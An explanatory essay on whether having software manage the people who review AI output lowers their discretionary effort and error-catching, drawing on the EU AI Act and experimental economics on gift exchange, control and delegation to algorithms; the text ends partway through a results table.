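# Does delegating supervision to AI erode the human effort that oversight depends on?

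## Why oversight depends on human effort, and who supervises it

Human oversight of AI means watching what an AI system produces while it is in use and stepping in when something is wrong, to prevent harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written scan report is doing oversight, and so is a recruiter who checks how an AI system ranked job applicants.

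People usually oversee AI as part of a job, so someone sets their targets, rates them and pays them. Employers now leave some of that managing to software. Research in economics and psychology gives some reason to worry about this, because people often work harder than they must for an employer who treats them well and hold back when they feel distrusted or unfairly judged. It is much less clear whether people respond the same way when software supervises them, and whether any lost effort would let more AI errors through.

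### One reviewer, one shift

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to draft replies to customer complaints, and a person must approve each reply before it goes out. Software gives the reviewer 240 drafts at the start of an eight-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each. The reviewer sees a grade from a second AI system beside each draft and clicks "approve" or "reject". *Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) presents a tool for evaluating AI applications in which reviewers also audit an AI judge's suggested labels, but they must pick a label from a list instead of approving or rejecting the suggestion. This design is meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without checking it enough oneself.

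Twelve of the 240 drafts are tests. The bank already holds a reference answer for each, and the software compares the reviewer's decision with it. In *How Do You Grade the Graders?*, the company Qure.ai describes its own version of this check. Its annotators answer without seeing the trusted answer, and the software scores them against a frozen copy, so a doctor's later edits to the trusted answer can't change scores already issued. At the end of the shift, the bank's software combines speed and agreement into one score, writes a paragraph of feedback and sets the next day's quota, and no person reads any of it.

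Using software to supervise workers is not unusual. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* lists fifteen managerial uses, including allocating work, tracking work speed, setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and keeping a leaderboard.

The reviewer opens a draft reply that quotes a fee. The attached verdict is "acceptable", but the reviewer half remembers that the fee has changed. Approving the draft would take a few seconds, while looking up the current fee schedule takes six minutes. The reviewer looks it up, finds that the AI system has been using last year's schedule, and corrects the draft. Colleagues must have already approved other replies with the same mistake, so the reviewer spends ten more minutes writing to the team that maintains the system.

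The reviewer did poorly by the bank's measures in this quarter of an hour. The reviewer fell eight drafts behind, and the agreement score did not change because the draft was not one of the twelve used to calculate it.

The bank can measure speed to the second and agreement wherever it has a reference answer, but agreement is poor evidence of care when errors are rare. If one draft in a hundred contains a serious error and the twelve test drafts are typical, the chance that all twelve are sound is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 89 percent. A reviewer who approves everything unread will therefore get a perfect agreement score on almost nine shifts in ten. Planting known errors among the tests would help a good deal, but only with kinds of error that someone at the bank has already thought of. The reference answer can also be wrong, in which case the reviewer who looked harder loses a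 point. Qure.ai's engineers gave up on a single number for annotation quality and use a different measure for each task, because different tasks produce different kinds of error.

The second look at the fee and the message to the maintenance team are even harder to score, because no reference answer can exist for a report that nobody asked for. The bank could count reports, but reviewers would then have a reason to file them whether or not they had found anything. *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* (Konjen, 2025) argues that mentoring, informal leadership and creative contributions drop out of algorithmic evaluation because they are difficult to measure. The argument is conceptual and comes with no data, but it also applies to unprompted reports.

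### Reviewers, managers and oversight chains

Here, a reviewer is a person whose job is to check the output or actions of an AI system. A manager is whoever assigns, evaluates, pays or monitors the reviewer, and an AI manager is software in that role. AI-mediated management is any arrangement in which software does some or all of this managing, with or without a human manager above it. Discretionary effort is effort beyond what the contract requires or the employer can verify, such as the sixteen minutes spent on the fee.

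A reviewer is seldom the only check on an AI system. A manager may check the reviewer, for example, and such successive checks form an oversight chain. Gaube and colleagues describe a broader structure with at least three layers. Some people correct single outputs as they appear, others monitor the system's overall behaviour and retrain it when it drifts, and compliance staff enforce regulations and contracts. Someone who finds a risk they cannot fix is supposed to flag it to another layer. In the bank, this happened only because the reviewer chose to write the message. If the reviewer had pressed "approve" instead, the developers would have seen an excellent approval rate and not learned of the risk.

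Adding more people does not always make oversight more careful. Gaube and colleagues worked through a hiring example and found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

### How much of the managing goes to software

In the mildest arrangement, AI advises a human manager. The software reports that the reviewer was slow today, and a team leader decides how to interpret this. The team leader can consider what the score leaves out, such as the fee schedule, if they have heard about it.

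A bank can go further and let the software decide in the manager's name. The reviewer then receives feedback signed by the manager, who may only have skimmed it. The reviewer still has a person to thank or resent, and may also draw conclusions about a manager who handed the job over.

In the most complete form of delegation, there is no human manager. Software sets the quota, scores the shift and adjusts the pay, and nobody is in a position to notice a favour. We may learn little about the other arrangements from an experiment on one of them.

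Surveys give a rough idea of how common such tools are. The OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries whether their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. In the United States, 90 percent said yes, compared with an average of 79 percent across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40 percent in Japan. These numbers are high, but the definition is broad. It includes tools that only collect data on workers and tools that use no AI. For evaluation tools alone, the average in the four European countries was 35 percent. Desmarais (2025), writing for Euronews, reports that in a study for the European Commission, a quarter of European workplaces automated decisions traditionally made by managers. None of these figures measures how often software manages the people who review AI.

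### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stop the system. For certain biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some law enforcement and border uses.

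These duties are not yet in force. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in regulated products. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation postponed the Annex III date in July 2026 from 2 August 2026. Annex III includes AI used in credit assessment and in employment. The high-risk rules therefore cover the software that scores the reviewer, which needs its own overseer, but may not cover the bank's complaint drafts.

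The Act has much less on whether the overseer will want to do the job well. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, all of which concern what the person is able to do. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the person actually intends to reduce the risk. Someone who meets the first three conditions but is unwilling to make the effort is still not effective. They find little direct equivalent of the fourth condition in the Act, though they grant that its penalties push people towards compliance and that automation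 bias can also bear on intentions.

EU law goes further for gig work. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, protects the people who oversee a platform's automated decisions from dismissal and discipline for doing that job. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act offer overseers no comparable protection. Overseers with such protection have less reason to keep quiet about problems, but it gives them no added reason to check decisions carefully. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that making oversight work more motivating and satisfying could make overseers more likely to have the right intentions. This is plausible, but it is only a design proposal.

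Under Article 26, employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, so reviewers who have an AI manager will often know that software is used to evaluate them.

### Four routes from AI supervision to effort

The reviewer may have taken the second look to return a favor. Economists call it gift exchange when an employer gives more than it must and workers respond with more effort than they must. A reviewer whose team leader lets them go home early feels slightly obliged to the leader. Software can grant the same early finish, but the reviewer may see no kindness in it and feel no obligation. If people reciprocate less with software, they would also resent it less, so they might retaliate less against a harsh quota from software than against the same quota from a person. Researchers can isolate this effect with a chosen-effort task, in which a person or a program sets participants'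 wages and the participants then pick an effort level from a cost table. Only the source of the wage varies, but the drawback is that participants do no actual work.

Perceived fairness is separate from kindness because it concerns how a decision was made. The reviewer might accept a low score from a team leader who listened to an explanation but reject the same score from a program that could not listen. Scenario surveys can show whether people judge the two procedures differently. To learn whether that judgment changes behaviour, researchers have to give people the same outcome through different procedures and then observe how they work.

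People can lose effort under an AI evaluator simply because they doubt its accuracy, even if they don't resent it. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) had American volunteers write fundraising messages for a food charity and told them that either people or an AI system would rate the result. The volunteers thought the AI was less able to pick out effective messages, less fair and less transparent. Some earned one cent for every point of the rating. A writer who believes the AI will register only half of any improvement expects half a cent for each point of real improvement, so it makes sense to try less hard. Abel and colleagues call this the instrumental channel and distinguish it from a motivational one, the broader psychological burden of having an algorithm as overseer. Experiments can separate the two by varying what workers hear about the evaluator's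 accuracy, or by observing work that no evaluator will see, which doubt about the scoring gives workers no reason to neglect.

AI supervision could also raise effort. A human team leader reads a handful of drafts, has favourites and forgets things. Software can score every draft by the same rule on the same day, which gives workers who were coasting or overlooked a reason to try harder. Company records from before and after such a system is introduced are an obvious place to look for this effect, especially where some teams got it earlier than others, because the stakes are real and the data can cover months. But it is rarely clear from them what caused a change. A company that brings in an AI manager tends to change the quota, the feedback and the pay at the same time, so any of the four routes could explain the result.

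Stronger incentives also create a problem for oversight, because they draw effort towards whatever the software scores. Gaube and colleagues warn of productivity targets that reward accepting AI outputs quickly over engaging with them critically. If the bank pays more for speed, the reviewer loses more pay by spending those six minutes with the fee schedule.

### Output, effort and caught errors

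The bank's measured output could therefore improve while its oversight gets worse. Measured output is what the software counts, such as drafts cleared and agreement with reference answers. Discretionary effort is work the reviewer chooses to do, such as taking a second look or reporting a problem unprompted. Error-catching, the outcome that matters for safety, is the share of the AI system's real mistakes that the reviewer finds and stops.

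Even in a simple task, extra effort can improve the result only slightly. Abel and colleagues timed their volunteers without telling them and had a separate group of people rate the messages. An extra 162 seconds of writing (one standard deviation) went with a rise in quality of only 0.08 standard deviations. The link between a reviewer's time and the errors caught could be weaker or stronger than that, depending on which checks the reviewer drops. Skipping second looks does no harm when drafts are sound but could do a great deal when they are doubtful. Effort also has limits, since a hard-working reviewer with no access to the fee schedule would have missed the mistake.

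Measuring how well a reviewer catches errors takes a lot of work, because someone must first find the errors. If one draft in a hundred contains a serious error, the bank's reviewer sees between two and three per shift. To distinguish a reviewer who catches 80 percent of them from one who catches 60 percent, by the usual statistical standards, the bank would need about 80 errors for each reviewer. Experts would have to reread some 8,000 drafts per reviewer, the equivalent of more than thirty full shifts. Planting known errors would take less work but make the test less realistic. Regulators face the same choice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive trials of whether oversight works. A checklist would confirm that the bank has a trained reviewer and a reject button, but not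 that the reviewer catches errors.

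## Gift exchange between employers and workers

Economists became interested in gift exchange because of a group of clerks who did more work than their employer required. The sociologist George Homans, who published his findings in 1953 and 1954, spent six months observing ten young women who recorded customers' payments on ledger cards at an American utility company. The company expected 300 cards an hour and mildly rebuked anyone who fell short, but the women averaged 353. They all earned the same wage, and promotion, which two of them had turned down, usually meant more responsibility for the same money.

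Akerlof (1982), in *Labor Contracts as Partial Gift Exchange*, pointed out that ordinary economic theory cannot easily explain this. If the women disliked working faster than 300 cards an hour, they should have slowed to 300, since nobody paid them for the rest. If they didn't mind, the company should have raised the standard for the faster ones, who would still have preferred this job to any other they could get. Neither happened. Akerlof proposed that the women had come to care about each other and the company, and that the extra cards were a gift to the company. In return, the company gave them lenient rules and a higher wage than they could earn elsewhere. Leniency mattered because two of the women barely met the standard, at 306 and 308 cards, and the whole group might have seen a higher standard as a poor return for their extra work. According to Akerlof, workers judge whether a wage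 is fair by comparing it with their own past wages and with what similar people get, including those out of work.

Akerlof also thought that workers grow attached to the institution itself and treat it rather like a person, as in his example of "the friendly bank". A reviewer with an AI manager might therefore still feel some loyalty to the employer.

Homans also reports that the women made an average of 0.55 errors an hour. The two fastest, at almost 440 cards an hour, made slightly more errors per hour than average but about the average number per card. So their gift to the company was speed without greater accuracy.

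This is one interpretation of ten people's behaviour, and Akerlof granted that a more complicated conventional model might also explain it. A proper test has to vary the employer's generosity and keep everything else the same.

### The laboratory game

Fehr, Kirchsteiger and Riedl ran an early test of this kind in *Does Fairness Prevent Market Clearing?* (1993). Their follow-up, *Gift exchange and reciprocity in competitive experimental markets* (1998), had a similar design and an added control. Its participants were students in Vienna, who played buyers and sellers of a good whose quality the seller chose. The game works the same way if we call the buyers employers, the sellers workers, the price a wage and the quality effort.

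In each round, employers called out wage offers, and any worker could accept any offer. There were always more workers than jobs. Each worker who had accepted an offer then chose an effort level between 0.1 and 1 from a cost table, which makes this a chosen-effort task. Nobody could fine a worker for choosing 0.1. The two sides sat in separate rooms and never learned whom they were dealing with, so a worker could not build a reputation with a particular employer.

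The payoffs, in Austrian schillings, were:

- worker: wage − 30 − cost of effort
- employer: (126 − wage) × effort

The cost of effort rose from 0 at the minimum to 6 at an effort of 0.5 and 18 at the maximum.

Suppose everyone cares only about money. A worker then chooses an effort of 0.1 whatever the wage, because more effort costs the worker money without raising the wage. Employers foresee this, so they have no reason to pay more than 30, the lowest wage at which a worker breaks even. The employer makes 96 × 0.1 = 9.6 schillings, and the worker earns only a small fee that the experimenters paid for trading.

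The actual average wage was 74. At that wage, a worker who chose an effort of 0.5 instead of 0.1 gave up 6 schillings and increased the employer's earnings by 20.8. Many workers made similar choices, and effort rose with the wage. All ten workers who accepted a wage below 40 chose the minimum effort. Of the 40 workers, 28 clearly gave more effort when they were paid more, nine showed little or no relation between wage and effort, and three gave less effort when they were paid more. Employers earned between 16 and 21 schillings on average in three of the four sessions, well above 9.6, but only 8.4 in the fourth.

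The control treatment tested whether employers paid well out of generosity alone. The same people traded in a market where the experimenters fixed the quality, so workers could not return a favour. Workers got 14 percent of the available surplus in that market, compared with 46 percent when they could choose their effort. Employers evidently paid more because they expected something back.

### How robust is the laboratory result?

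Engelmann and Ortmann (2002), in *The Robustness of Laboratory Gift Exchange*, argue that the classic game makes reciprocity look stronger than it is. In the 1993 experiment, the net gain from extra effort could be as much as eleven times its cost, which made it easy to be generous. Employers also could not lose money by offering a high wage. The selfish choice was the lowest effort level available, so a worker who chose carelessly or at random could only err upwards, which would look like kindness.

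Engelmann and Ortmann changed these features in 13 sessions in Berlin and Zurich. In most sessions, even a selfish worker would choose an effort well above the minimum, so participants could deviate from the selfish choice in either direction. Much of the play was close to what selfish players would be predicted to do. Engelmann and Ortmann found little positive reciprocity but substantial negative reciprocity, in which workers punish poor treatment.

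Reciprocity survived in an experiment in Russia with very high stakes, which Engelmann and Ortmann themselves cite, so small stakes are probably not the main problem. The difference seems more likely to come from how much a kind act demands of the giver relative to the good it does. For reviewers this ratio varies a lot, because a second look takes the same time whether or not the draft contains a serious error.

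*The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (Bartling, Fehr and colleagues, 2025) also finds a more modest effect in the laboratory. Its experimental markets had seven employers and ten workers and lasted fifteen rounds. When employers could break their wage promises, they usually did, and even workers inclined to reciprocate put in little effort. When promises were binding but dealings were anonymous and one-off, some workers answered high wages with high effort, while others did the minimum regardless of pay. The average response was too small to make high wages profitable.

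High wages could be profitable when employers could also recognise individual workers from round to round, provided that the employers started out trusting. They then offered good wages to people who had worked hard before. Some of the extra effort in such a market comes from self-interest, since workers want good offers later. An AI manager could sustain that self-interested effort, because software can track and reward performance. But this works only for effort that is recorded, and a reviewer's second look usually isn't.

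### A simple model

A small model helps to separate what an AI manager might change from what it might leave alone. A worker who receives a wage w chooses effort e to maximise

w − c·e²/2 + (a + r·k)·v·e

The second term is the cost of effort, which rises faster and faster as the worker does more. In the third term, v is the value of a unit of effort to the employer. The weight the worker gives that value has two parts. One is baseline regard, a, which is what the worker feels for the employer or the job regardless of how anyone has behaved lately. The other is r, the strength of the worker's reciprocity, multiplied by k, the kindness the worker perceives. k is positive for kind treatment and negative for unkind treatment.

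The worker adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to them. This gives c·e = (a + r·k)·v, so

e = (a + r·k)·v/c

The wage cancels out because the worker receives it either way. A higher wage raises effort only if the worker sees it as kind, which increases k.

Suppose a = 0.2, r = 0.3 and v = c = 1. These numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic easy.

| How the worker sees the manager | Perceived kindness (k) | Effort (e) |
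|---|---|---|
| Kind | 1 | 0.50 |
| Neutral, or a machine with no intentions | 0 | 0.20 |
| Careless, for having delegated the job | −0.2 | 0.14 |
| Unkind | −0.5 | 0.05 |

If workers see a machine as having no intentions, k is zero whatever the machine does. An employer who replaces a kind manager with software then loses 60 percent of the effort, while one who replaces an unkind manager gets four times as much. The overall effect depends on the mix of kind and unkind managers being replaced. With one kind manager for every two unkind ones, average effort is (0.50 + 0.05 + 0.05)/3 = 0.20, the same as under the machine. The common worry that AI supervision erodes goodwill therefore applies only where workers felt goodwill under their human managers.

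But workers may also react to the employer's decision to use the machine. If they take it as a sign that the employer can't be bothered with them, k falls below zero and even a lenient program gets less effort than a neutral person would. A reviewer who gets an easy quota from the software may instead credit the bank, in which case some of the kindness still counts.

### Pay rises that wear off

Laboratory participants who tick an effort level do no actual work, so they don't get tired or bored. In *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, Gneezy and List (2006) tested gift exchange on people doing real jobs who did not know they were in an experiment. Gneezy and List hired 19 students for six hours to enter a library's books into a database at $12 an hour. After explaining the task, they told nine of the students that the pay would be $20 instead. In the first 90 minutes, the better-paid students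 entered an average of 51.7 books each, compared with 40.7 for the others. After that, the two groups did not differ significantly.

Gneezy and List got a similar result with 23 students who went door to door raising money for a research centre. Before lunch, those whose pay had unexpectedly doubled to $20 an hour raised $11.00 an hour, while the others raised $6.40. After lunch, the better-paid students raised $7.03 an hour and the others $6.63. With the same budget, the employer would have done better in both jobs by paying the lower wage. The samples are too small to rule out a modest lasting effect, but the large early effect shrank within a day.

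If gratitude for a pay rise fades this quickly, a reviewer who has worked under the same terms for two years may no longer feel any. Replacing their human manager with an AI on the same terms would then destroy little gratitude. But human managers occasionally do new favours, such as allowing an early finish or offering thanks. Each favour could renew the effect, though neither experiment tested this.

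### Thermos bottles and pay cuts

The kind of gift can also matter. Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2012), in *The Currency of Reciprocity*, found that non-monetary gifts had a much stronger effect on workers' performance than money of equal value. According to a blog summary, *Kube, et al. (2012) on Non-Monetary Gift Exchange in the Workplace* (2015), workers typed bibliographical data for three hours. Some got an unexpected 7-euro bonus and others a thermos that cost 7 euros. The cash did not raise output. DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work*, put the increase from the non-monetary gift at 25 percent. They also cite a later experiment by Kube, Maréchal and Puppe in which a pay cut lowered output by 20 percent.

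When Kube and colleagues let workers choose between cash and a thermos bottle, the workers preferred the cash but then worked as hard as if they had received the bottle. A preference for the bottle therefore doesn't explain why it motivated workers more than cash did. Kube and colleagues concluded that the thought behind a gift is what counts. On this view, a bonus that software pays out automatically is among the weakest gifts, because nobody had to think about the worker.

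DellaVigna and colleagues repeated both kinds of treatment with far more people and found much smaller effects. They hired 446 people for a day of stuffing envelopes, mostly for charities, in batches of 20 minutes. Before the last two batches, some workers learned that the charity would raise their pay from $7 to $14 per batch. Others got the usual $7 and a gift-wrapped thermos worth $14, and others had their pay cut to $3. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on output. The results rule out a gain of more than 2 percent from the thermos and a loss of more than 4.4 percent from the pay cut. A short survey suggests that the gifts did make people happy.

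### Speed and extra work

Part of the reason is that people can't easily work much faster, even for money. Paying 20 cents per envelope instead of a flat fee raised output by only 12 percent. From this, DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that a 10 percent increase in motivation raises output by about 1 percent, whereas the simple model above assumes it raises effort by 10 percent. With their estimate, the kind manager in the illustration would get about 10 percent more envelopes than the neutral one, rather than two and a half times as many, and the unkind manager would get about 14 percent fewer. So a large change in goodwill could easily go unnoticed in a count of finished work.

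DellaVigna and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments on whether people would stay to do extra work, which they can vary more freely. In the first, 300 people coded data for two hours for $60. An assistant then asked whether they would help for up to another hour. Those offered no extra pay and given no gift stayed 2.5 minutes on average. An unexpected $15 beforehand added 5.6 minutes, a thermos of the same value added 4.2, and a thermos at the start of the job added 6.6. The effect of the early thermos had not worn off after two hours. Cash did about as well as the thermos, contrary to what Kube and colleagues found. Pay did more than any gift, with people staying 15.6 minutes at 25 cents a minute and 29.9 minutes at 50 cents.

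The other experiment comes closest to oversight. DellaVigna and colleagues paid 2,000 online workers $1.60 each to check 40 mailing addresses against Google Maps, and told them that about one address in ten was wrong. They then asked the workers to check up to 20 more. Without extra pay or a gift, workers checked 3.8 more on average, and an unexpected gift of 40 cents raised that by 1.9. Paying one cent per extra address, at most 20 cents in total, raised the average to 8.4.

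This is a search for rare errors, as in the bank, but DellaVigna and colleagues measured how many extra addresses workers checked, not the share of wrong ones they caught. They also dropped workers with high error rates from the analysis, as they had planned in advance. That makes sense for a study of willingness to work, but it means the experiment can't show whether a gift makes people more careful.

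What the reviewer did with the fee is closer to doing extra work than to working faster, because looking it up and writing to the maintenance team were both optional. But the workers in these experiments were asked to help, while nobody asked the reviewer to look up the fee. DellaVigna and colleagues suspect that an explicit request makes it easier to return a gift.

### Does it matter who benefits?

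In the simple model, effort rises with v, its value to the employer. The evidence is mixed. Englmaier and Leider argued that a gift should work better when workers can repay it, and tested this by varying how much the work affected the manager's own pay. In Kessler's review of field studies of gift exchange, the treatment with a bonus for the manager was among those in which at least some workers produced more after a surprise pay increase.

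DellaVigna and colleagues found that workers barely responded to how much their effort benefited the employer. Workers stuffed only 1.7 percent more envelopes, a statistically insignificant difference, when a donor doubled what each envelope would bring in. Online workers checked slightly fewer addresses, if anything, when each error they found saved the university a dollar instead of fifty cents. Gifts were also no more effective when the employer had more to gain.

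The results may differ because workers in Englmaier and Leider's study could repay a particular person, while those in DellaVigna and colleagues' study could only help an organisation. If so, replacing a human manager with an AI would remove the person workers want to repay. This is a guess, since the studies also differ in other ways.

Workers did care whether their work had any use at all. In the envelope experiment, they did some batches as training, knowing the organisers would throw those envelopes away. When the envelopes counted, output was 10 percent higher at the same piece rate. DellaVigna and colleagues call this pattern "warm glow", in which people get some satisfaction from doing their part, or feel that they ought to do it, and the exact size of the benefit hardly matters. The model can accommodate this if v stands for a typical value of the work rather than what each unit brings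 in.

### How much reciprocity there is to lose

DellaVigna and colleagues also estimated the baseline and the response to gifts on a common scale, by comparing each with the effect of pay. Before any gift, workers in the envelope experiment put a weight of 0.46 on the typical benefit to the charity, where 1 would mean valuing it as much as their own money. The surprise pay rise raised the weight by 0.15, the thermos lowered it by 0.09 and the pay cut lowered it by 0.04, but none of these changes is distinguishable from zero. Among the online workers, the baseline was 0.10 and the gift added 0.08. For the two-hour job, they could not determine the baseline, but the gifts added between 0.18 and 0.36.

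Employers may therefore have less reciprocity to lose than the laboratory games suggest. If the envelope estimates are accurate, and an AI manager eliminates all the goodwill from a generous pay rise but leaves the baseline unchanged, motivation would fall from 0.61 to 0.46. Output would fall by about 3 percent, which a company would struggle to detect.

The loss looks different for voluntary extra work. People who got the $15 gift stayed about eight minutes after a two-hour job, and without it they would have stayed two and a half. Removing the gift cuts the unpaid help by roughly 70 percent, although that is only five or six minutes. A loss of that size could still matter for oversight if the minutes would have gone to the right draft, since the reviewer's check of the fee took six minutes.

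These experiments may understate what happens in ordinary jobs. The researchers hired strangers for a few hours to exclude any continuing relationship. A reviewer who has worked for the same team leader for years may feel a good deal more than someone who has just received a thermos from a charity. The experiments also provide little evidence about long-running resentment. Even in the short run, the evidence on unkind treatment is inconsistent, with a 20 percent drop after a pay cut in one field experiment and almost none in another. If people punish unkindness more readily than they reward kindness, as Engelmann and Ortmann found in the laboratory, software that workers regard as neutral could raise effort in badly managed teams.

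Baseline regard seems to account for the larger part of workers' motivation in the envelope experiment, and it may not survive a change of manager. Workers produced less when they knew their envelopes would be thrown away. A reviewer whose scores, feedback and quota all come from software whose output no person reads could come to suspect that their corrections are also discarded.

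## What workers infer when a decision is delegated

A quota of 240 drafts requires the same amount of work whoever sets it, but a reviewer may draw conclusions from who set it. A team leader has presumably thought about the team and decided that 240 is fair, or that people need pushing. If software sets the same quota, the reviewer may assume that no such thought went into it. Economists study these inferences with games in which the consequence of a decision stays fixed and only the decision-maker changes. The decision-maker may be someone who gains or loses by the result, a neutral third party, a random device or an algorithm. Because the payoffs are the same each time, any difference in how workers respond most likely comes from what they infer from the decision.

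### Minimum requirements and distrust

The standard experiment on distrust is Falk and Kosfeld's *The hidden costs of control* (2006). In this chosen-effort task, a participant acting as a manager could either leave a worker free to choose an effort level or impose a minimum. Imposing the minimum reduced workers' effort. Falk and Kosfeld argue that workers took it as a sign of distrust and gave less in return. Economists call this loss the hidden cost of control.

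A manager can lower workers' average effort by imposing a minimum. Suppose half of the workers would freely give 30 units of effort and the other half would give nothing, for an average of 15. The manager then requires at least 10. The selfish workers go up from 0 to 10, but if the generous ones feel insulted and also give only 10, the average falls to 10. If everyone instead gave a required minimum of 20, the average would rise to 20. When control drives everyone to the minimum, it raises the average only if the minimum is higher than the average that workers gave freely.

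Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012) repeated the experiment four times. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) report in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* that the fall in effort was not always large enough to cancel out what the manager gained from control. Other experiments they review suggest that the setting matters. Schnedler and Vadovic found no drop in effort when workers saw the monitoring as legitimate, while Riener and Wiederhold found that even weak monitoring reduced effort when the people involved had social ties. If that holds at work, a spot check from a reviewer's long-time team leader could offend the reviewer more than the same check from software. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer found that fewer people cut their effort under control online than in a laboratory. The experiments with algorithms described below took place online, so they may understate how strongly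 people react in person.

The bank can set a reviewer a minimum for drafts but not for second looks, so if the quota offends the reviewer, second looks could fall to zero. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite field experiments by Belot and Schröder and by Herz and Zihlmann in which monitored workers got worse at the things nobody monitored.

Workers may reward a manager who could impose a minimum level of effort but chooses not to. In *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control* (2018), Burdin, Halliday and Landini compared restraint by the manager with restraint by a neutral third party. Workers were equally free in both cases, but they gave more effort when the manager held back. Only the manager's restraint showed that the manager was willing to rely on them.

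### Less responsibility, on purpose or by chance

A minimum also limits what the worker can do, so a worker who resists it may just dislike the restriction. Abraham and Krcal (2026), in *(De)motivational effects of feeling (dis)trusted*, avoided this problem by using a decision that cost the worker nothing. They recruited 301 workers, mostly in their early twenties, through a Czech university and grouped them into "firms" of one manager and two workers. Each worker got a fixed wage of 150 crowns and 40 "work hours". A worker could keep an hour, which was worth half a crown, or send it to the manager. Each hour sent was worth one crown to the manager if it came from one worker and five if it came from the other.

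In some firms, the manager read both workers' answers to four personality questions and then chose whose hours would be worth more. In the others, a random device chose. The choice did not affect either worker's wage or the value of the hours they kept.

Workers whom the manager had passed over sent 9.4 of their 40 hours on average, while workers given the same minor role by chance sent 16.4, so the manager's intention cut effort by about 42 percent. The gap was still between five and six hours after Abraham and Krcal adjusted for each worker's generosity in an earlier round, when both workers counted equally. Being picked by the manager raised effort much less, from 24.0 hours among workers picked by chance to 26.2, and with about 75 workers in each group that difference could easily be noise.

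The managers earned about the same either way, because the hours they lost were the least valuable to them. A bank might lose more, because a reviewer working through supposedly minor complaints can still come across a serious error, and the bank would then need the effort it had discouraged.

The design probably made the slight look worse than it was, because the workers did not know that the manager had to favour someone. They could imagine that the manager had turned down an equal split.

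Abraham and Krcal suggest two reasons for the drop. Compared with workers in the random group, passed-over workers thought the manager expected 6.7 fewer hours from them, so they may have felt less guilty about sending little. Raters who did not know which group each worker was in also judged that passed-over workers described more negative feelings. Workers answered the questions about expectations and feelings after choosing their effort, so some may have been justifying that choice.

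The two reasons apply differently to an AI manager. Suppose the bank's software moves a reviewer to a queue of trivial complaints. The reviewer may not feel slighted, since no person preferred a colleague. But the software has scored every shift for a year, so the reviewer may well conclude that the bank now expects less of them, which they would have no reason to conclude from a random draw. Experiments that replace a manager with a random device therefore remove both the intention and the judgment, while an AI manager may remove only the intention.

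### Loans that the lender did not decide on

A manager who delegates a kind decision may lose the credit for it. Researchers can study this with a trust game, in which one player may send money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to give back. A receiver who cares only about money gives back nothing, so any repayment indicates another motive, such as gratitude or a sense of fairness.

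*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026), published by the Dutch pension research network Netspar, adapts this game to lenders and borrowers. Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the lending decision than when the lender had made it personally. Repayment fell further when the delegate was an automated algorithm rather than another person. The monetary incentives and the information available to players were the same in each case.

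The comparison with a human delegate separates two parts of the loss. One part comes from delegating at all, so a team leader who passes decisions to a human deputy could expect it too. Only the further drop is due to the algorithm. Studies that compare a human manager with an AI manager without also testing a human deputy will attribute both parts to AI.

Borrowers said they repaid less because the lender seemed to show little effort or involvement, especially when an algorithm had made the decision. Kube and colleagues similarly concluded that the thought behind a gift is what counts. A borrower who receives the same loan on the same terms loses nothing when the lender delegates, so the complaint must be about the lender's attitude. But borrowers who kept the lender's money have a motive to find fault with the lender, so their stated reasons are weaker evidence than how much they repaid.

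Lenders were more willing to delegate to an algorithm than to a human, even though borrowers punished delegation to an algorithm more. The lenders may not have foreseen this reaction, or they may have thought the algorithm's decisions were good enough to make up for it. An employer choosing between a human deputy and an AI manager could make the same mistake. But repaying a loan takes a single decision, while reviewing takes sustained attention, so reviewers might respond less sharply or show their resentment in some other way.

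### When ChatGPT decides for someone

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) report a much larger experiment, in which 2,905 people recruited online played five standard two-player games. ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for one player in each pair. That player still received the resulting money, so anyone who was less generous towards ChatGPT left a person with less money.

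When the partner's identity was known, participants made one decision in case the partner decided personally and another in case ChatGPT did. The averages across these versions of the experiment were:

| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Sends money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Returns money when trusted (out of 6 units) | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperates when defecting always pays more | 56% | 49% |
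| Cooperates when it pays best if both do | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most popular of five options, to match the partner | 69% | 60% |
| Offers a share of 10 units, which the partner can reject | 4.81 | 4.53 |

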